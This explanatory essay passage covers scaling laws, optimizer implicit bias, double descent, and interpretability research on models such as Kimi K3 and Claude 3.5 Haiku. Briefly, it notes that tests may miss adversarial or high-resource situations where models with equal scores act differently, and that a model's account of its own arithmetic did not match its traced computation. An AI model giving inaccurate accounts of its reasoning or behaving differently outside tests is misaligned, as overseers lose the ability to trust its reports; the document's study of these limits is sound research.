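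The proven constants are also too small to give useful parameter counts. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the bound with ε/512 in front of the square root. Even with ε and the other constants set to 1, n·d must exceed 262,144 times the term for the number of parameters before the theorem guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1. The theorem still shows how the required size grows. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves related results with fewer assumptions about the inputs and the formulas.

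The theorem has little bearing on large language models, because they don't fit their training data this closely. K2 trained on about 15 tokens per parameter, so it has far too few parameters to store the unpredictable part of each token.

### Scaling laws

Developers use scaling laws, short formulas fitted to the losses of many training runs, to predict how large a language model should be. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation. The online textbook *Scaling Laws* summarises two lessons from this period, that a network's depth and width matter much less than its total size and that training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

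In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Their values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though later researchers who re-analysed the data got somewhat different ones.

The law explained why some models of the time were too big for their data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took a similar amount of computation. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93, and it also did better than Gopher in practice.

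Researchers still use formulas of this kind, but they now fit the constants separately for different designs and data. *Complex KDA* (2026) fits separate constants for several designs, including Kimi Delta Attention, a component of K3 that reduces the work of handling long texts. Each fitted formula predicted, with only a small error, the loss of a larger model that was left out of the fit. In one formula that *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) reviews, the mixture of training data changes only the constant E.

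Rare cases may also explain why the loss declines smoothly. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) ranks the patterns in the data from most to least common and treats the loss as coming from the patterns ranked below the last one the model has learned. With more parameters, more data or more training steps, the model learns patterns further down the ranking. Each new pattern is rarer than the one before, so learning it reduces the loss by less.

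### What a better design saves

A scaling law describes what gradient descent achieves with one design, so it sets no minimum size for formulas in general. In the 2022 law, a design that halved A would need nearly eight times fewer parameters (2^(1/0.34)) to match the original's size term. Actual improvements since 2022 have been large. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed to run a model with a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year, not counting better hardware. Combining this estimate with three based on training gives a factor of about 2.5 a year.

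Moonshot AI reports a similar gain from its K2 model to K3. *Kimi K3* reports an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" and attributes it to changes in the design, training methods and data. One of the changes lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, this lowers the loss slightly but requires about 4 per cent more computation in training.

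The gain may mean that K3's methods could match K2 with 2.5 times less computation. K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10^24, operations. If so, dividing the saving equally between parameters and data would reduce each by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. A model that used 20 billion parameters per token and was trained on 9.8 trillion tokens would roughly match K2. The equal division is a guess based on the 2022 law.

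That saving applies only to the parameters in use for each token, and the total may not shrink. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on K2's technical report, describes a scaling law that Moonshot AI found for mixtures of experts. With computation held fixed, adding experts steadily lowers the loss, even though the model uses no more of them at a time. K2 has 384 experts per layer and uses 8 at a time, and K3 has at least twice as many of each. So some of K3's efficiency probably comes from having more parameters in total.

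In the experiments on invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found that an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as many facts as a model of the same total size with 32 experts, which used just 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time. This suggests that idle experts are useful because they still store facts. Better designs can therefore reduce the computation per token much more easily than the number of parameters the facts require.

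Moonshot AI used the gain to build a larger model, so we can't tell from K3 how small a model as good as K2 could be. K3 has 2.7 times as many parameters as K2 in total and uses 3.25 times as many for each token.

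## What a small error leaves undetermined

A scaling law predicts how low a model's loss will be, but many different formulas can have the same loss. One example and two parameters are enough to show this. Suppose the formula is

w1·x1 + w2·x2

and the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and output 5. The loss is zero whenever w1 + 2·w2 = 5. The settings that satisfy this equation form a straight line, and every one of them fits the example perfectly.

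### One example, three answers

Both parameters start at 0. The second input is twice the first, so the slope for w2 is always twice the slope for w1. Gradient descent therefore moves in the direction (1, 2) and reaches a perfect fit at w1 = 1 and w2 = 2. Sign descent changes both parameters by the same amount, so with small steps it ends at (5/3, 5/3). Coordinate descent changes only the parameter with the steepest slope, which here is always w2, so it ends at (0, 5/2).

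| Method | Parameters | Ordinary length | Largest entry | Sum of entries | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5/3 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 5/2) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

All three formulas predict 10 for the inputs (2, 4), and they agree whenever x2 is twice x1. For (1, 0) they disagree, and other perfect fits give every other possible answer. The setting (5, 0), for example, predicts 5. The training example is equally consistent with all these predictions, so the answer depended on the search method. The shortest perfect fits, (0, 5/2) and (5, 0), have a single term, but gradient descent and sign descent both found longer formulas.

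Test data can fail to distinguish these formulas. If x2 is also twice x1 in every test example, and the outputs follow one of the formulas on the line, then all of them have a test error of zero.

### Which perfect fit each method prefers

Each method in the table has the lowest value for the norm that defines its steps: ordinary length for gradient descent, the largest entry for sign descent, and the sum of the entries, ignoring signs, for coordinate descent. For gradient descent, this holds whenever the formula is a sum of fixed terms with adjustable coefficients and the loss is the squared error. The gradient is then a weighted sum of the training inputs, so descent can change the coefficients only along combinations of those inputs. It can reach only one perfect fit, the one closest to the starting point.

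Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues showed in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) that neither the step size nor the use of random batches changes this result, provided training converges. Momentum doesn't change it either if the parameters start at zero. The starting point does matter. From (3, 0), gradient descent ends at (3.4, 0.8) and predicts 3.4 for the inputs (1, 0).

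Other kinds of steepest descent have no such rule. Gunasekar and colleagues tested steepest descent on a problem with two examples and three parameters, using a norm between ordinary length and the sum of the entries' absolute values. Different step sizes led to different perfect fits, and even tiny steps did not lead to the perfect fit that was smallest in that norm. Coordinate descent can also miss the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) repeats that steepest descent need not follow a rule like gradient descent's.

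In classification, the formula outputs a score, and only its sign determines the class. Suppose the inputs (1, 2) belong to the positive class and the loss is e^(−score). This loss never reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing and only their direction settles. Gradient descent settles on the direction (1, 2) and sign descent on (1, 1). For the new inputs (4, −3), the first direction gives a score of 4 − 6 = −2 and the second gives 4 − 3 = 1, so the two methods assign these inputs to opposite classes.

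Gunasekar and colleagues studied this loss in cases where a straight-line formula can classify every training example correctly. They proved that, with small enough steps, every kind of steepest descent tends towards the largest possible margin, wherever it starts. The margin is the lowest score of any training example divided by the size of the parameters, measured in the norm that the method uses. A score counts as positive when the predicted class is right.

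*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended part of this result to deep networks, including relu networks without constants inside the relus, assuming infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly with a low enough loss, a smoothed version of the method's own margin never falls. The final direction also meets the usual slope conditions for a maximum, although a larger margin may exist elsewhere.

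Experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that these late preferences explain only part of a model's accuracy. The networks had to copy a teacher with few non-zero weights, which should suit coordinate descent. Coordinate descent did produce more runs with good test accuracy, but those runs did not always have the largest margins. When the researchers switched from gradient descent to another method just after the network had fitted its training data, test accuracy barely changed. They concluded that early training matters a good deal.

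Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the methods people use in practice, on pairs of handwritten digits. Just after fitting the data, Adam increased the same margin as sign descent. It shifted towards gradient descent's margin only at losses below about 10^−7, which ordinary training seldom reaches. Shampoo ended with the largest margin in the spectral norm. Muon's steps are similar to Shampoo's, so it may do the same, but they did not test Muon.

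### Double descent

Although many formulas fit the training data, training can still pick one that predicts new data well. Statisticians long taught that test error falls as a formula gains parameters, then rises once the formula has enough of them to fit the noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern they named double descent. The rise in test error can peak at about the point where the formula has just enough parameters to fit every training example, and the error then falls again as more are added.

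The peak occurs because too few formulas fit the training data perfectly for there to be a good one among them. Suppose there is one training example, its output of 1 is pure noise, and its only input is 0.1. A perfect fit needs a coefficient of 10, which will cause large errors on new inputs. If we add a second input, equal to 1 in this example, gradient descent starting from zero reaches coefficients of about 0.1 and 0.99, which still fit the noise perfectly but are much smaller.

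The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose 100 examples have independent bell-curve inputs and outputs that are pure noise with variance 1, so the best prediction is always 0. Gradient descent fits one coefficient per input, starting with every coefficient at zero. With p coefficients, the expected squared distance of its predictions from 0 is p/(99 − p) when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101.

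| Parameters | Added test error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The error in this table has no first descent because the data contain no pattern to learn. When data do contain a pattern, the early parameters reduce the error by capturing it. Very many surplus inputs can also raise the error, since the smallest fit spreads a real pattern thinly over them, just as it spreads the noise. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how well the kind of fit the method tends to produce suits the data. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) mentions later work by Belkin and others that found curves with any number of peaks.

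### A soft preference for simple functions

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of this is new or special to neural networks. He traces double descent back to at least 1989. He also discusses a 2016 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that puzzled many researchers. Zhang's image classifiers could fit random labels, yet the same kind of network predicted well after training on the true labels.

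Wilson's explanation is that a learning method can keep a huge candidate space as long as it prefers simple functions among those that fit. His main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term:

(error on the data) + γ·w1² + γ²·w2² + γ³·w3² + …

where γ is greater than 1. If the data lie on a straight line, the high powers stay close to zero because they cost more and are not needed. If the data are complicated, the polynomial can still use them. Wilson compared a polynomial of degree 15 with this penalty to ordinary polynomials of degrees 2 and 15, on three problems and with various amounts of data. The penalised one was as good as or better than the others throughout. One of degree 150 gave reasonable curves for structured data and could also fit pure noise perfectly, much like Zhang's networks.

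A theorem makes the argument precise. Fix a code for describing formulas before looking at the data, and let K be the number of bits that the trained formula takes in that code. If there are n independent examples and the error is a rate between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

where the test error is the average over all data from the same source. For a single formula chosen in advance, the chance that its training error is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). The proof allows each formula a share of the total risk δ, and a formula of K bits gets the share δ/2^K. Setting the two quantities equal and solving for ε gives the square root.

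With a million examples, a 20,000-bit description and δ = 0.05, the test error is at most 8.3 percentage points above the training error. The bound does not include the number of parameters or the size of the candidate space, so a large network can have a useful guarantee if its trained parameters compress well. Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6 per cent error for a network with millions of parameters on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. A network that has memorised random labels does not compress well, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for it.

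It is less clear why trained networks compress well. Wilson reports evidence that larger networks often compress to smaller files than smaller networks do, and calls the reason an open question. Simple functions may take up most of the low-loss region in a large network's parameter space. He cites experiments in which researchers tried random parameters, without gradient descent, until the loss was low, and got networks that predicted new data about as well as trained ones. If simple functions do take up most of that region, the preference for simplicity comes partly from the shape of the network and partly from the search method, whereas in the one-example problem it had to come entirely from the search method.

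A simple function in this sense need not have a short formula. A polynomial of degree 150 whose higher-power coefficients are nearly zero has a graph that is almost a straight line, but it has 151 terms. A short formula can also produce a complicated curve. Applying 4x(1 − x) ten times in a row takes only 30 operations and gives a curve with 512 peaks between 0 and 1. Even a well-compressed network of 20,000 bits is hundreds of times longer than Newton's law of gravitation.

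### A polynomial that training approaches but never reaches

A network can also have a tiny error on data from a short formula without containing that formula. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, trained networks on a polynomial with six terms:

x¹⁰ − 2x⁸ + 2x⁵ + 3x³ − 2x² + 5

The training data were 10,000 values of x between −1 and 1. The networks had hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 units, with 461 parameters in total, and used smooth functions instead of relu. Kranz and colleagues tried five such functions, with 20 random starts for each. As the loss fell towards zero, the overall size of the parameters kept growing.

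They proved that this must happen under certain conditions. With the smooth functions they consider, a network's output grows no faster than a straight line when x is very large. A polynomial of degree 2 or more grows faster, so the network and the polynomial cannot be equal everywhere. With these functions, a network of a given shape that matches the polynomial at enough points must also match it everywhere. So with enough data, no setting of the parameters has a loss of exactly zero.

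But the loss can get as close to zero as anyone likes, even in a network of fixed size. The softplus function, s(z) = ln(1 + e^z), shows how. Two softplus units can approximate x² with the formula

(4/h²)·(s(hx) + s(−hx) − 2·ln 2)

where h is a small number. The units are slightly curved near zero, and the multiplier outside magnifies that curvature.

| h | Multiplier | Largest error for x from −1 to 1 |
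|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 0.000004 |

The parameters must grow without limit for the loss to approach zero. If they stayed within a fixed range, they would keep returning close to some setting where the loss was exactly zero, and no such setting exists. Kranz and colleagues proved that descent with infinitely small steps behaves this way once the loss is low enough, provided the network is large enough for the polynomial. Their proof does not cover ordinary training, which uses finite steps, but their experiments showed the same growth there, even without an especially good start. The result does not hold for relu networks, which have a best setting, or for training with weight decay, which limits the parameters' growth.

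The two formulas diverge far from the training data. With h = 0.1, the softplus formula is within 0.0004 of x² throughout the training range, so a test on new values of x between −1 and 1 would not reveal the divergence. At x = 10 it gives 96 instead of 100, and at x = 100 it gives about 3,446 instead of 10,000.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of gap in a problem whose correct law is known. Kepler could predict the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to many other motions. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

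Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and turned the positions into 20 billion tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the model to output the force on a planet. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so positions alone do not determine the force. The training data therefore included two force values from each test system, which left only the distance to vary. Finally, for each of five random samples of solar systems, they used PySR to look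 for a short formula relating the model's predictions to the masses m1 and m2 and the distance r.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m1·m2/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m2) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m1)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance. To check the procedure, Vafa and colleagues repeated it with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the procedure can work when the predictions are good enough.

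These formulas describe the transformer's guesses about force after further training, not how it predicts orbits, and PySR returns a formula even for guesses that follow no law. The formulas vary greatly from sample to sample, which is better evidence that the guesses follow no single law than any one formula is that they follow a particular wrong law. In a separate test that also suggests there is no single law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The model often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for similar ones.

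They found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. When the networks were fine-tuned to output the whole board, they often got some pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The original training had rewarded only predicting the next move, and many different boards allow the same moves.

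Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the transformer's design caused the problem. Dividing the coordinates into bins gives neighbouring positions unrelated starting values, and training had only partly corrected this. They used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

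Two positions are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2·(current position) − (previous position) + acceleration·Δt²

so a network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which gives the force. With two positions, a weighted sum of the network's internal values reproduced the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions the figure fell to about 0.9, but the internal values then gave the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The network had gone from something like Newton's method to something like Kepler's.

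The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. Choosing the model with the lowest error would therefore have meant choosing the one that represented the force less well.

Much of the original finding still stands after the reply. Liu and colleagues studied a simpler problem than the original, with a single planet orbiting a fixed sun of constant mass. They did not fine-tune their networks to output forces or extract a law from the results. A value that can be read from inside a network may also have no effect on its predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Newtonian version would work better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. It is plausible because a passing star would pull a planet off its ellipse, while the law of force would still apply.

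### Equal scores and unfamiliar inputs

If a model makes errors on 1 per cent of 10,000 independent test examples, its error rate on further examples from the same source is very likely between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. But this rate is an average over one source, so we can infer little from it about rare inputs. Suppose two models behave identically except on one input in a million. A test with 10,000 examples has a 99 per cent chance of containing no such input, in which case the two models will get the same score.

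In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed that such differences are common in practice. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used in training, such as the starting parameters. The models in each set had nearly the same test error, but their results varied much more on inputs chosen to differ from the training data, such as blurred photographs or images of eyes from a type of camera not used in training.

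Short formulas have the same problem. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Error-Based Optimization*, gave several symbolic regression programs 20 points with inputs between −1 and 1. Formulas with quite different structures fitted the points closely, but their curves separated sharply when plotted between −3 and 3. This is weaker evidence than D'Amour's, because it compares formulas by their fit to the training points, while D'Amour's models had equal test error.

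The inputs that matter most for safety are often missing from tests. For example, someone may be trying to make the system misbehave, or the system may have access to equipment and money that it never had in a test. A developer cannot tell from a test score alone whether the model will act in these cases as it did in the test. A model that behaves well in them can have the same score as one that doesn't, and a larger test of the same kind may not separate the two.

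A test on the right input can determine what a small error leaves open. In the problem with one example, a single measurement at (1, 0) would settle both parameters. But the right input is often hard to find. A straight-line formula with 1,000 inputs and 100 training examples leaves at least 900 independent directions in which the coefficients can change without affecting the fit, and a neural network has no simple list of directions to check. Developers can train several models and look for inputs on which they disagree, which shows where the data did not determine the answer. Agreement is less informative, because the training method may have biased all the models in the same way. For example, ten runs of gradient descent from zero on the one-example problem would all predict 1 for the inputs (1, 0), even if the true answer were different.

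## How much of a learned formula people can read

A test can miss the inputs on which two formulas disagree, but anyone who can read the formulas can work out which inputs to test. In the problem with one training example, the settings (1, 2) and (0, 5/2) are simple enough to do this at a glance. Kimi K3's parameters are also public, but how much a person could learn from them depends partly on what counts as reading.

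### What counts as reading

Researchers call a readable model "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the word had no agreed meaning and that people used it for several different things.

The most demanding of these is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and carry out every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. Newton's law of gravitation and the nine-parameter network are both simulatable. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton pointed out that the limits of human thought keep its possible meanings within a few orders of magnitude, and K3 is not simulatable under any of them.

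A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can state. Few people could work through the 380 or so equations of FRB/US by hand, but an economist can say what each one is for.

A post-hoc explanation accounts for one output without necessarily showing how the model reached it. For example, a diagnostic program might display similar past cases to support its diagnosis. People explain their own decisions in much the same way, and their explanations are unlikely to describe how their brains work.

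Lipton disputed the common claim that linear formulas are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear formula with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a small network. Even a clearly labeled coefficient can mislead. For example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the formula also includes old age and weak immunity.

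Explaining a single output also gets harder when a formula contains products. For the inputs (2, 3), the formula x1·x2 gives 6. Setting either input to zero removes the whole 6, so by this measure the two inputs contribute 12 in total, and any rule for dividing the 6 between them is a convention.

Lipton's terms are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable methods, describes symbolic regression as aiming for simulatability and still calls interpretability ill-defined.

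### Does seeing the formula help?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured what people gain from seeing a short formula. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. One version used two features, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The other used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some people saw the coefficients, and others saw only the predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the formula was presented.

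In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the predictions best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no coefficients.

Seeing the short formula did not make people follow its predictions more closely, although on average they would have done better to copy them. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula overpriced because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who had seen the formula corrected this mistake less than people who had not.

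The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, but a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself.

However, the researchers found the flaw by reading the formula. They noticed the large coefficient for bathrooms and designed the apartment to exploit it. Reading a formula can evidently help someone look for mistakes, even if it does little for someone using it to price an apartment. The participants were also laypeople who all worked with one kind of formula, so engineers might behave differently.

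Other experiments suggest that people can understand a formula in one way without understanding it in another. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no sign that the number of features affected people's ability to tell which model was more accurate. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a quiz with separate questions about a formula's output and about how it behaves when one variable changes.

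### Kimi K3 in print

If each parameter takes ten characters to print, including the sign, the decimal point and a space, a page of 3,000 characters holds 300 parameters. FRB/US would fill only 127 pages, even with 100 coefficients in every equation. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill about 9.3 billion pages, or 19 million 500-page volumes. If each volume is 3 centimetres thick, they would take up about 560 kilometres of shelf.

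The 104 billion parameters that K3 uses for one token would still fill about 690,000 volumes, and the next token may use a different set. Printing each parameter with half as many characters would halve all these figures. But the volumes would contain only the parameters, and writing out the whole calculation without names for intermediate results would take vastly more space.

K3 is too long to simulate by hand, but its length alone does not stop people from understanding its parts. Similarly, anyone can look up an article by its title in an encyclopedia of thousands of volumes.

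### Units without names

Training does not give a unit a name or a single role. Researchers often try to name a unit by collecting the inputs for which its value is highest. These inputs sometimes have an obvious theme, but often they do not. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image classifier that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in small networks in 2022. Two units can represent three features, A, B and C, as follows:

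| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, these are three arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. To recover the features, the next layer can compute

A = relu(u1)

B = relu(−0.5·u1 + 0.87·u2)

C = relu(−0.5·u1 − 0.87·u2)

where u1 and u2 are the values of the two units. If only B is present, the three sums are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the relus turn the negative ones into zeros, so the answer is exactly right. If A and B are both present, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87, and the next layer finds A and B at half strength. The arrangement therefore works well when features rarely occur together, as cats and car bonnets rarely do.

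All three features change unit 1, and each is represented as a direction across both units. A network with more units can represent far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. To read such a network, researchers first have to find the directions.

Researchers also have to find which parts of the network produce a given behaviour, a set they call a circuit. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in a 2025 paper that many versions of this search are NP-hard, and that many remain hard even when an approximate answer would do. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites their work and presents a way to find circuits with provable guarantees.

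The exact cover puzzle from earlier shows how such a result can arise. The puzzle had the items 1 to 6 and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. Build a network with one first-layer unit for each triple, and let each of these units output 1 on the input of interest. For each item, add a second-layer unit

relu(1 − s)

where s is the sum of the first-layer units whose triples contain that item. The final output is 1 minus the sum of the second-layer units. With every unit in place, each s is at least 1, so the second-layer units are all zero and the output is 1.

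If setting some first-layer units to zero leaves an item without a triple, that item's second-layer unit rises to 1 and the output falls. The output stays at 1 only if the remaining triples include every item. Six items need at least two triples, and two are enough exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method that always found the smallest sufficient set of first-layer units would therefore solve every exact cover puzzle. As with symbolic regression, this concerns the worst case, and a researcher may be content with a small circuit that isn't the smallest.

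### Addition on a clock face

The best-known success in reading a trained network involved a very small network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum exceeds 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right, and much later in training it began to get the others right too.

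Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. A clock face, which adds modulo 12, shows the method with smaller numbers. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. The network has the sine and cosine of each angle, and it combines them with the identities

cos(a + b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a·cos b + cos a·sin b

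For 270 and 150 degrees, the cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, so its angle is 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. This is correct, since 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. Going past 12 needs no special rule, because angles repeat every 360 degrees.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score,

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b)·cos c + sin(a + b)·sin c

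where a, b and c now stand for the angles. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other one. On the clock, 2 o'clock scores 0.5·0.5 + 0.87·0.87, or 1, and its neighbours score 0.87.

With 113 hours on the clock, neighbouring answers have much closer scores, and the right answer scores 1 while the next best scores 0.9985. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from several clocks that run at different speeds. A second clock that runs 14 times as fast increases the gap from 0.0015 to about 0.1, because an answer that nearly fits one clock usually fits the other badly. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five speeds. Removing these five from its calculation ruined the predictions, while removing the other speeds slightly improved them.

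So people can read this network in a strong sense. They can state its method, check it and explain why it works for pairs outside the training data. But the task has an exact rule, and the researchers knew the mathematics that the method uses. Even on this task, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found later in 2023 that networks with slightly different designs learned another method that works equally well. It averages the two points on the clock face instead of multiplying sines and cosines.

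### Tracing one answer in Claude

Large language models are much harder to read, and most work on them tries to explain one output at a time. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answered particular prompts. They first trained a substitute for part of the model. The substitute expressed the original's internal values using 30 million features, only a few of which were active at once. They then worked out which active features affected which others on the way to the answer.

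One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The trace led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to the answer, Austin. To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California. The model then answered Sacramento, which showed that the Texas features were a real intermediate step.

The researchers also traced how the model calculated 36 + 59. They found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but did not match the calculation they had traced.

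Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples came from the successes. Even a successful trace covered only part of the calculation. Each trace also explains only one prompt, so the Dallas result does not show how the model finds the capital of every state, let alone what it would do when someone asks it to hide a mistake.

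### Networks trained to be easier to read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train networks that would be easier to read. They criticised earlier methods, including Anthropic's, for hiding complicated calculations inside features that people only partly understand. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest entries in each table to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections cannot easily be used in many unrelated calculations.

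The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, a program searched for a circuit, the smallest set of parts that could do the task while every other part stayed frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only a task's circuit from the model severely damaged its performance on that task.

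One task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines which mark comes next.

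Another circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Anyone who understands this can predict how it will fail. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tried long lists, and the full model made this mistake. Stray opening brackets in a comment caused the opposite mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which is some evidence that they use a similar method.

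The parts of a circuit also have connections that the task does not use:

| Task | Main parts in the circuit | Their connections to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing quoted text | 4 | 41 |
| Tracking the type of a variable | 7 | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 |

Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the first circuit by following its connections, without knowing the task, but they doubt this for the other two. Each of the three took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had picked them because they looked simple.

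A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. If that ratio held at the scale of Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, a sparse equivalent would need at least 3 × 10^26. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

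Their alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the internal values of each into those of the other. In one test, they changed the number in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

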